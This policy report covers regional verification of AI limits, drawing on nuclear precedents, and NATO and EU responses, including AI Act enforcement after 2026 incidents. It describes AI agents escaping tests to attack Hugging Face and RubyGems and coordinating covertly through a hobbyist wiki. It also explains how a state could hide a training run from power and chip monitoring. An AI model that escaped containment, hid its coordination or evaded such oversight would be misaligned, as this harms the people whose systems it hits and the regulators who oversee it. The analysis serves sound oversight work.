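Participants in every region wanted military AI to comply with international law. They also wanted governments to buy more carefully, because most of the states expect to import these systems. Participants across the regions worried about armed groups and criminal gangs, most strongly in Africa. A treaty between states does not bind such groups, so limits on sales and transfers would help most against them.

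Participants also widely supported human control, especially in Islamabad, but they had no common definition of it. Some asked whether an officer merely pressing a button counts as human control. Some wanted to draw on the UN talks about lethal autonomous weapons, while others feared that this would confuse two separate subjects. A regional agreement would need to be more specific, perhaps by listing the decisions that a person must approve and the information that person must have seen. During a tabletop exercise, participants suggested that a commander's screen should show whether civilians are present and an estimate of the harm to them.

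Nuclear weapons divided the regions more sharply. The Blueprint for Action, produced at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024, mentions them, and several Latin American and Caribbean states objected that such language could legitimise weapons their region has long opposed. Representatives elsewhere considered AI and nuclear weapons a "low hanging fruit" for dialogue, and some participants hoped to extend the American and Chinese promise to other nuclear-armed states. The two positions may be compatible, because Latin American governments could call on nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of launch decisions without endorsing any text about the responsible use of nuclear weapons.

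States disagreed more fundamentally about what "responsible" military AI means. Several Latin American and Caribbean states argued that making weapons more lethal is irresponsible. Other governments held that a responsible state must adopt AI because of how wars are now fought, provided that it respects the law. A region could agree on rules for targeting without resolving this disagreement, but it probably couldn't agree on a ban.

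Participants in the exercise also chose which assurances a government should put first when it buys a military AI system. Independent third-party review drew a low share of the votes across regions, and almost none in Islamabad. Europeans and North Americans were more open to it. Afina cautions that participants were choosing under limits of time and money, and that a low rank does not make a measure unimportant. Still, governments that give low priority to outside review of their own purchases are unlikely to welcome inspectors from a neighbouring state.

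All of this is much better evidence of what came up than of how many governments would sign an agreement. Afina mostly writes of "a number of" states without giving a count, and some participants did not know how the hosts had chosen whom to invite.

Participants in the exercise proposed zones around sensitive infrastructure in which AI-enabled systems would not operate. These would be fairly easy to check, because a neighbour with radar can often see whether a drone has entered a zone, whereas it has no comparable way to see whether a person approved a strike.

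### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each had a uranium enrichment plant that no international inspector visited. They gradually opened up to each other. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, lists a cooperation agreement in 1980, a Brazilian visit to Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and an Argentine visit to Brazil's plant at Aramar in 1988. In 1991 the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

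Under the system shared by Argentina and Brazil, each government reports every change in its stocks of nuclear material, a periodic balance for each area of a plant, and a list of the material physically there. Inspectors then check the reports against the plant by counting items, measuring and sampling the material, and examining the seals and cameras that would show whether anyone had moved it between visits. Each country's inspectors visit the other country's plants. Most of the year they work in their own country's nuclear industry, so they understand the plants they inspect.

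ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 112 inspections that year, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 further visits to verify the design of plants. The agency found no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. ABACC says it carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and had 75 facilities under its control. The method is also cheap. NTI puts the agency's resources at about $20 million over roughly its first 1,200 inspections.

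Two friendly governments might overlook each other's cheating, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects nuclear sites in Argentina and Brazil. Under an agreement in force since 1994, it works alongside ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, but draws its own conclusions. If it found a violation, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Military secrecy has been harder to handle. A working paper circulated by the United Nations explains that the agreement allows a state to use nuclear material to power submarines, under special procedures. Brazil is building such a submarine, and its 2026 statement described regular consultations since 2022 on procedures that would protect sensitive technology while assuring inspectors that nobody had diverted the fuel. These partners have inspected each other for three decades and still need years to agree on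 one military project. Neighbours without that history would find it harder to open a military data centre to inspectors.

For civilian AI, two states with data centres of similar size could copy much of the system. Belfield proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and records every transfer, along with random audits. This is easier than it was for nuclear goods because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

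Diversion is harder to detect with chips than with uranium. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but an operator can misuse chips just by running a different program on them, and inspectors who count the racks will find nothing missing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. A trained model is the hardest case, because someone can copy it to a portable drive and leave the original untouched.

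### Euratom inspects companies directly

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began work in 1958 and made a common authority responsible for inspections. Its treaty lets the European Commission send its own inspectors to civilian nuclear sites in any member state, with access at all times to the relevant places, records and people. If a company refuses access, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice. Penalties range from a warning to the withdrawal of the company's nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration for four months because it had breached the safeguards rules.

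When inspectors do not work for any one government, states do not have to accuse one another over a discrepancy, and small members get the same protection as large ones. An AI inspectorate of this kind could enter a data centre, examine its records of computing jobs and penalise a company that had hidden a training run.

Euratom also legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that European companies use for civilian purposes. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a computing centre owned by the region. Its operator could require every user to declare large training runs in advance and record what the machines did. That would be far easier than imposing the same duties on private data centres that companies had already built.

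Euratom's inspectors have no authority over material that a state has assigned to defence, so they cannot inspect French warheads. The same exemption would leave a wider gap for AI, because an army can use the same chips and the same model as a bank. Other regions would need many years to build a commission and court with as much power over companies as the EU's. Even the EU's inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas if the model that worried them was being trained there.

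### Nuclear-weapon-free zones and the powers outside them

States that don't have a dangerous technology can still try to keep it out of their region. The 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean did this through the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967. It bans them from making, testing, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons.

The countries that had nuclear weapons lay outside the region and the treaty could not bind them, so its drafters added two protocols for outside states. Under the first, those with territories in the zone (the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands) apply the ban there. Under the second, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.

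All the outside states have ratified the protocols that apply to them, though some added declarations about when they would no longer consider themselves bound. Ratification took 25 years, ending with France in 1992. Some members were slow too. Brazil ratified the treaty in 1968, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor records, but put it fully into effect only in 1994.

Southeast Asia has had less success with outside powers. In 1995, ten states signed the Treaty of Bangkok, which set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone and took effect in 1997. As of mid-2025, none of the five nuclear powers had signed the treaty's protocol, although China had said it was willing. The zone covers the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, and the United States and others objected that the protocol could restrict their ships and submarines.

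Outside powers accepted the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone because it required them to give up little, whereas the Bangkok protocol would affect sea lanes that their navies use every day. A region that wants promises about AI should therefore start with ones that Washington and Beijing can make without giving up much. Members could ban the use of AI agents against one another's hospitals, power grids and water systems, and invite both governments to sign a protocol making the same promise to the region.

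An AI zone would have to ban actions rather than objects. A state can promise to keep nuclear warheads out of an area because a warhead has a physical location. But a model running in a data centre in Virginia can break into a network in Jakarta, and anyone in Jakarta can download an open-weight model. Members would usually discover a violation only after the attack, and would then have to prove who was responsible.

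### The Vienna Document and its failure over Ukraine

The exchange of notice about military exercises that began at Helsinki in 1975 grew into the Vienna Document, which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last updated in 2011. It has four main mechanisms:

- Each state tells the others every year about its forces, their locations and its plans for new equipment.
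- It gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 troops or more, or with large numbers of tanks or guns.
- It accepts up to three inspections a year of areas where others want to look, and must let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request.
- If another state asks about an unusual military activity, it has to explain within 48 hours.

For years these visits and reports were routine, even between Russia and NATO members. But the rules let governments skip advance notice of exercises that surprise their own troops, and Russia used this exemption to hold very large ones. A state can also refuse further inspections for the rest of the year once it has had three, even if tension is rising.

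The system then failed when Ukraine needed it. In March 2014, armed men turned back unarmed military visitors from OSCE states at the edge of Crimea. In February 2022, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain why its forces were massed on Ukraine's borders. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, skipped the meetings that followed, and invaded on 24 February. The document set no penalty for ignoring the request or missing the meetings, and Russia could have blocked one because the OSCE works by consensus.

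Ukraine's request had some value, since a refusal to explain is itself a warning to governments willing to act on it. But notice and visits can only prevent a war that neither side wants, and they will have the same limit when applied to AI.

States could adapt the mechanisms for AI fairly easily. They could give notice of exercises with large drone swarms and of tests that give an AI agent internet access. If one state asked another about a stray agent over a crisis channel, the second could have the same duty to explain within 48 hours. Quotas for visits would also help, by making visits routine rather than accusatory.

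Visitors would learn less about autonomous weapons than they do about armies. An armoured division takes weeks to assemble and is visible in satellite images. A software update can allow a drone to attack without human permission within minutes, and the drone would look the same. Notice of 42 days would therefore be of little use. States would do better to exchange descriptions of a weapon's operating modes and the rules for switching between them, although visitors could not confirm that the descriptions were complete.

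### How visible is a forbidden training run?

Training has the largest physical footprint of the three activities, so it seems the easiest to monitor. Suppose a region's states agree to announce every training run above 10²⁵ operations, and one of them decides to hide a run of that size. Each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's theoretical speed, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

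1. The run needs 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 290,000 chip-days.
3. To finish in 90 days, the state needs about 3,200 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 4.5 megawatts.

A commercial data centre often draws several times as much power as a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so nobody watching the electricity grid would notice the run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs fifty times the computing. A state can also reduce the power a run draws by taking longer to complete it.

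| Size of run | Duration | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 year | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 90 days | 161,000 | 225 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 1 year | 40,000 | 55 megawatts |

A 225-megawatt site uses about as much power as roughly half a million European households do on average. It needs a substation, high-voltage lines and extensive cooling, all of which are visible to satellites and grid operators. A 55-megawatt site is still a large building, but not an unusual one. A developer could also split the training run across ten sites of 22.5 megawatts each, though it would lose some efficiency because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

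Better hardware will make training runs harder to detect because they will use less power. A chip that delivered 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and used 2 kilowatts would cut the power needed for the 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations from 225 megawatts to about 129. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount halved every year, after three years a developer could match the capability of today's 225-megawatt run with about 28 megawatts on the original chips. States would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep covering equally capable models, and a lower threshold is harder to monitor.

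A state may not need a full training run, because it could train an existing open-weight model further for hacking. If this took 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the smaller run, 32 chips could finish it in 90 days, drawing about 45 kilowatts. The chips would fit in a few server cabinets in an office basement.

Even a very large power draw does not prove that a data center is being used to train a model, since it could be used to answer questions for millions of customers instead. Training does leave some trace, because power use swings as thousands of chips work and pause in step. But these swings can damage grid equipment, so operators have good reason to smooth them out with batteries.

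### What chip records and inspections can add

States can use data on power use to work out where to look for the largest runs, but to find smaller ones they need to know where the chips are. A chip registry would give them this information, and inspectors could check it with a small random sample. Suppose the registry lists 50,000 chips in one country, and the government has secretly moved 3,200 of them to another site. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 6.4% chance of being missing. If they ask to see 45, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.936⁴⁵, or about 5%, so they would have about a 95% chance of detecting the removal.

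This works only if the chips have moved. To detect a forbidden job on chips that are still in their racks, inspectors need to know how the operator is using them. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres should send auditors regular usage reports with customers' names removed. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets. Inspectors would visit occasionally to check for tampering and confirm that the reports were accurate.

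A registry covers neither smuggled chips nor chips rented abroad. Renting 290,000 chip-days at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. The records of such a job belong to the cloud company, which may be in the United States. Belfield's scheme builds on a duty for American companies to tell their own government about large jobs for foreign customers. A region would also need the US government to share that information with it.

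For most of the other limits, electricity and chips are beside the point, because a breach may need neither in any quantity.

| Limit | Could power use reveal a breach? | What states would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unannounced run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Partly: it could reveal a large enough site, but not its purpose | Chip records to confirm the capacity, then usage reports or inspection |
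| No unannounced run of 10²⁵ operations | No | A chip registry, random checks, and records from cloud companies at home and abroad |
| No use of a model that has failed its tests | No | Access for testers, and a digital fingerprint to show that the model in use is the one they tested |
| No attack without human approval | No | Tamper-resistant logs, and a joint investigation after an incident |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No | Inspection of command systems, which nuclear-armed states are very unlikely to allow |

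States may still want a limit that they cannot verify. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions gives officers and engineers a rule to cite when someone proposes to break it. A government also loses little by complying, even if its rival cheats, because a launch system that its leaders do not control endangers them too. But a state that obeys a ban on large training runs while its rival cheats may fall behind. That ban therefore depends on chip records and inspections, and a region can obtain only some of these without help from the countries where the chip designers and cloud companies are based.

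## What can NATO and the European Union do?

NATO and the European Union share 23 members, but they can do different things about AI. NATO can organise a military response to an attack, and it is adopting AI for its own forces, but it cannot tell a company how to test a model. The EU can, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break its rules, but it has no army. A government that belongs to both has to know which one can deal with a given problem. Norway (only in NATO) and Ireland (only in the EU) have fewer options.

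### When would a cyber attack by AI agents trigger Article 4 or Article 5?

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty has a low threshold, because a member can ask for consultations without proving who is responsible for the threat. The allies then discuss the matter in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body. Poland used Article 4 in September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace. NATO's top commander responded to the incursion by launching Eastern Sentry, an operation to reinforce air defences on the eastern flank, according to *Security cooperation formats in the Baltic Sea Region* by the Warsaw research centre OSW.

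Article 5 applies only to an armed attack. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders agreed that a cyber attack could qualify and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks could together amount to an armed attack. They have never published a threshold, and past cases suggest that it is high. Estonia did not invoke Article 5 in 2007, when cyber attacks disrupted its banks, ministries and newspapers for weeks. No ally invoked it after NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion worldwide by an American estimate. Albania's prime minister considered invoking it in 2022, after Iranian hackers attacked government systems, but decided against it. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

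The legal question still depends on how much damage an attack does and who is responsible, but AI can make both harder to establish. Suppose a hostile intelligence service sends a thousand AI agents to break into a thousand clinics and water companies. No single intrusion would come close to an armed attack. The 2021 wording lets the allies consider the intrusions together, but they would first have to show that one state was behind them all. That could be difficult, because anyone can download the same open-weight model, and agents can hide their origin by sending traffic through other people's servers, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

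Article 5 is least useful when no government intended any harm. If an agent escapes from a test at a company in the United States, a NATO ally, and shuts down a Danish hospital, Denmark needs the company to stop the agent and hand over its records, which a military response would not achieve. Article 4 would give Denmark a formal way to raise the matter with American officials, but a phone call between the two governments would be faster.

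Even if the allies invoked Article 5, some might send only a few cyber specialists. European governments also worry about whether the United States would come to their aid. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), published by ICDS, a research centre in Tallinn, reports that President Trump dodged a direct question about this after the July summit, where he and the other leaders had just reaffirmed Article 5.

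### NATO's AI principles and cyber bodies

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the principle most directly related to loss of control, means that operators should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. In 2022 the allies set up a Data and AI Review Board, which works to turn the principles into practical standards.

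The principles cover AI that NATO and its members develop or use for defence. They do not apply to the models that companies sell to everyone else, and they do not limit how capable a military system may be. NATO cannot punish an ally that ignores them.

NATO's cyber bodies have similarly narrow roles.

| Body | What it does | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NATO Cyber Security Centre, Mons | Defends NATO's own networks day and night | Does not run the defence of members' hospitals or power grids |
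| Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, Mons, agreed in 2024 | Tells commanders about threats in cyberspace, including to civilian infrastructure that armed forces rely on | Informs decisions that governments and commanders make |
| Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, launched in 2023 | Connects an ally under attack with experts from other allies | Depends on what those allies volunteer |
| Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, Tallinn | Does research and training, and runs the annual Locked Shields exercise | Sits outside NATO's command structure |

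NATO also has no hacking force of its own. To disrupt an attacker's servers, it needs an ally such as the United States or the United Kingdom to offer its national units.

These bodies could still help with AI security through existing cyber exercises. In Locked Shields, national teams already defend simulated networks, including power systems, against live attackers. The organisers could add AI agents to the attacking side to show allies how quickly their defenders notice them. This would require access to a model, but no new treaty or developer secrets.

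### What NATO's leaders agreed in Ankara

The declaration that NATO leaders issued in Ankara on 8 July 2026 mentions AI once, where the leaders say they are developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They set no limits on those models and made no commitment to test them or to report incidents. NATO's account of the summit (2026) adds that the allies endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to adopt new technology faster and agreed to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years.

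Adopting AI can improve security. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued before the summit that allies can use every capability available to their adversaries, provided they move first, according to The Next Web's report on Politico's interviews. But an army that puts AI agents on its command networks faces greater harm if an agent acts outside its authorised scope, and the declaration adds nothing to the 2021 principles on this risk.

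Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's cyber policy, had predicted that AI would receive little formal attention at the summit because, in her view, allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus. She expected them to talk on the sidelines instead. This fits ICDS's account of the summit, in which the European allies' main unspoken aim was to avoid a public argument with the United States. American control over access to the most capable models was an obvious source of such an argument.

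The declaration is only six paragraphs long, so AI was not the only subject to get a single line. Private talks may also have achieved something that does not appear in the text. But such talks give a ministry in Lisbon or Riga no promise that it can rely on in an emergency.

ICDS proposes that NATO change its procedures so that European allies can act through it, without an American veto, when the United States cannot or will not take part. The proposal is about defence planning and command structures, but the same change would let European allies use NATO's staff and networks to test American AI models together, even if Washington disliked the idea. ICDS expects such changes to be politically sensitive, and NATO has no summit planned for 2027 at which leaders could approve them.

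### Shared AI capabilities among the Nordic and Baltic states

A smaller group inside NATO, the Nordic-Baltic Eight, has promised more. Its members are Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden, and all but Iceland and Norway also belong to the EU. In Tallinn on 9 June 2026, the Nordic-Baltic Prime Ministers (2026) promised to "develop and implement shared and secure AI capabilities", including cooperation on infrastructure, data and computing power. They also promised to promote responsible and secure use of AI in crisis management, security and public services.

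The statement contains no budget, deadline or lead country for this. The group has no permanent organisation to do the work either. OSW describes it as an informal and flexible format, which Estonia chairs in 2026. But six of the members already share LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, with several other European countries. They could use part of such a machine to run open-weight models for their emergency teams.

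OSW also counts dozens of security formats around the Baltic Sea and finds persistent problems with exchanging information and dividing responsibilities. It advises governments not to create more. The Nordic-Baltic states would therefore do better to give the AI work to existing agencies, such as their national CERTs, than to set up a regional AI centre that would have to build its own contacts.

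### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect the EU as a whole.

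The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate unusually capable models below the threshold, which partly makes up for computing power being a crude measure of capability.

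A company that adapts someone else's model may escape these duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, it normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training an open-weight model further for hacking could take a hundredth of the original computing power.

EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

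- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise while they are developing the model.
- They must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.
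- They must protect the model, and the buildings and machines it runs on, against cyber attack.

The article does not define an adequate test or say how many days "undue delay" allows. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 supplies much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks developers to write down in advance which risks they will accept, to report on each model to the AI Office, and in most cases to use independent external testers. It also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from when the developer learns its model was involved.

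| Type of incident | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the binding duties behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI signed the whole Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

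### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, goes through the articles that now give it power over developers:

- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** lets it test a model itself or through experts, and demand the access it needs.
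- **Article 93** lets it order a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Usually it first holds a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
- **Article 101** allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers and refusing access to a model can also lead to fines.

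For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The Commission has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, with some support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers of general-purpose AI, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had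 not published proper summaries of their training data.

By then, the summer's incidents had raised more urgent questions for the AI Office. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack under the Act. But its agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May, and the public learned of this only in September, when independent researchers published their findings. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws.

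Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the AI Office, in which its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv says OpenAI did not, while Cornelißen, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's definition gives some support for that reading, since it covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Messages on a hobbyist's wiki fit none of these categories. Still, the agents had already learned to coordinate through a stranger's website, which was an early warning. Regulators will get few such warnings if the duty to report covers only serious harm.

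On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The AI Office then took the smaller step of sending OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, because it judged the documents they had voluntarily provided about their incidents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, which a panel of independent scientists had helped to write. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

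Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission needed to ask more questions. It had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

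The replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the second set of questions, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It has not fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers.

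### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Any formal case will have to address the Act's exemption for research. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that a company is still testing, however much damage the model does.

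The Commission accepts part of this argument. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. He gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. Bloomberg's sources describe another route, which is to treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development.

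The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, since a researcher should not need EU approval to try an idea, but much less sense for an agent with internet access. Even so, the Commission's reading is open to challenge, because an agent that breaks into a server has not been "placed on the market" in the ordinary sense. The companies have a stronger case for a model that no customer has used than for one they already sell in Europe, and OpenAI attributes most of the July attack to an internal research model. If the EU's courts side with the companies, the Act will not cover some of the most serious agent incidents so far unless it is amended.

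### What the Act leaves to armies and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The exclusion reflects the limit on the EU's powers over national security.

The Act does not apply at all to a model built exclusively for armies. A developer that sells one model to both banks and armies still has to evaluate it and report serious incidents, because the model is on the ordinary market. But the Commission can't examine what the army does with it. Models built only for armies could become more common in Europe, where Mistral and the German defence company Helsing have formed an alliance to develop military AI.

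Suppose a defence ministry tests hacking agents on its own version of an advanced AI model, and one of them gets into a civilian hospital in a neighbouring country. The EU's cybersecurity rules would require the hospital to report the intrusion, but the AI Act would not require the ministry to say that it was responsible. NATO's principle of governability would apply if the ministry's country were an ally, but nobody outside the ministry could enforce it. The two states would have to agree to warn each other, since neither organisation requires it.

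### What the Cyber Solidarity Act adds in an emergency

The EU's AI Act regulates developers but doesn't provide help with repairing networks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, provides that help and has three main parts.

The EU's alert system links national centres that collect signs of attacks. Centres from at least three member states can form a joint hub to share this information. The EU's emergency mechanism pays for tests of important organisations in sectors such as energy and health, and for a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies that respond to incidents. Member states that request help from the Reserve should get an answer within 48 hours. If several ask at once, the severity of the incident and the risk that it will spread across borders help determine which request takes priority. After a major incident, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can review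 what happened and recommend changes.

For incidents involving AI, the Reserve has one advantage over NATO because a government can call on it before anybody knows who sent the agents, or whether anyone did. But the Reserve is small, and a flaw that hit many countries in the same week would exhaust it quickly. In 2025 the Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run it for three years, which is about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 members.

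The EU is also trying to prepare defenders. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* (July 2026), Virkkunen promised a secure platform by the end of the year for testing how energy companies, hospitals and others can safely use AI in cyber defence. She also said that ENISA and the Commission would write a "blueprint" for deciding which European organisations get access to restricted models, and on what terms. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, ENISA was itself testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

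### An attack on a power grid shared by three members

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belong to both NATO and the EU. In February 2025 they disconnected from the Russian-controlled electricity system and joined the continental European one through Poland. Their grids run as one system, so a sudden loss of power in one country can cause blackouts in the other two.

Hackers have attacked power grids before. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In December 2025, attackers got into more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant, but did not cause a blackout.

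In this invented case, AI agents find an unknown flaw in control software that grid companies in all three Baltic states use. On a January evening they open circuit breakers at dozens of substations and then delete the programs that engineers would use to close them. Half a million homes lose light and heating, and nobody knows who sent the agents.

| Time | Who hears about it | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
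| Minutes | Grid operators in the three states and Poland | The operators isolate damaged sections, bring in reserve power and send crews to close breakers by hand |
| First 24 hours | National CERTs and energy regulators, who warn other EU states and ENISA; NATO, if a government tells it | CERTs share technical traces, and any of the three governments can call for Article 4 consultations |
| 2 days | The AI Office, if a developer knows that its model was involved and follows the Code | ENISA and the Commission answer requests for the Reserve, and the AI Office can question the developer |
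| Weeks | Allied and EU governments, as intelligence services share evidence of who was responsible | The EU can impose sanctions if none of its 27 members objects, and NATO can respond collectively if none of its 32 does |

Under NIS2, the companies have 24 hours to send national authorities a first warning. A separate EU code for the electricity sector sets a deadline of four hours after a company identifies a serious attack. The national authorities then work through two EU networks, one for CERTs and one for the officials who manage large cyber crises.

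No comparable rule obliges the three governments to inform NATO, although they almost certainly would. NATO's and the EU's own cyber teams have had an arrangement to exchange technical information since 2016. Political and classified exchanges are harder, partly because of the long dispute between Türkiye, which is only in NATO, and Cyprus, which is only in the EU. In practice, the Baltic governments would themselves pass much of the information between the two organisations.

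During the first night, only the grid companies can restore the power, and the spare parts and crews they have ready matter more than any treaty. After that, the options open to NATO and the EU depend on who sent the agents.

NATO matters most if a hostile state sent them. A single Baltic government could start consultations under Article 4, but invoking Article 5 would require every ally to accept that this was an armed attack. They would accept this more readily if people had died from cold or if damaged transformers would take months to replace. A four-hour blackout probably wouldn't be enough. The allies would also want evidence of who gave the orders, and some have better intelligence than others. Meanwhile, they could send specialists or reinforce air defences without invoking either article. The EU also has a mutual-defence clause, which France used after the Paris attacks of 2015,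 but it relies on the same national forces. The EU cannot order a counterattack, and its members keep control of their intelligence.

**If the agents escaped from a developer's test**, NATO can do little. The most useful evidence is in the developer's records, and the AI Office can demand it, but the developer may take weeks to reply, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in November. The Code's two-day deadline is shorter, but it starts only when the developer knows that its model is involved, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could restrict the model in Europe, but only the company or the US authorities could stop an agent already running in an American data centre.

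If criminals used an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the Commission could recall the copies. The response would be ordinary police work and network repair, with help from the Reserve.

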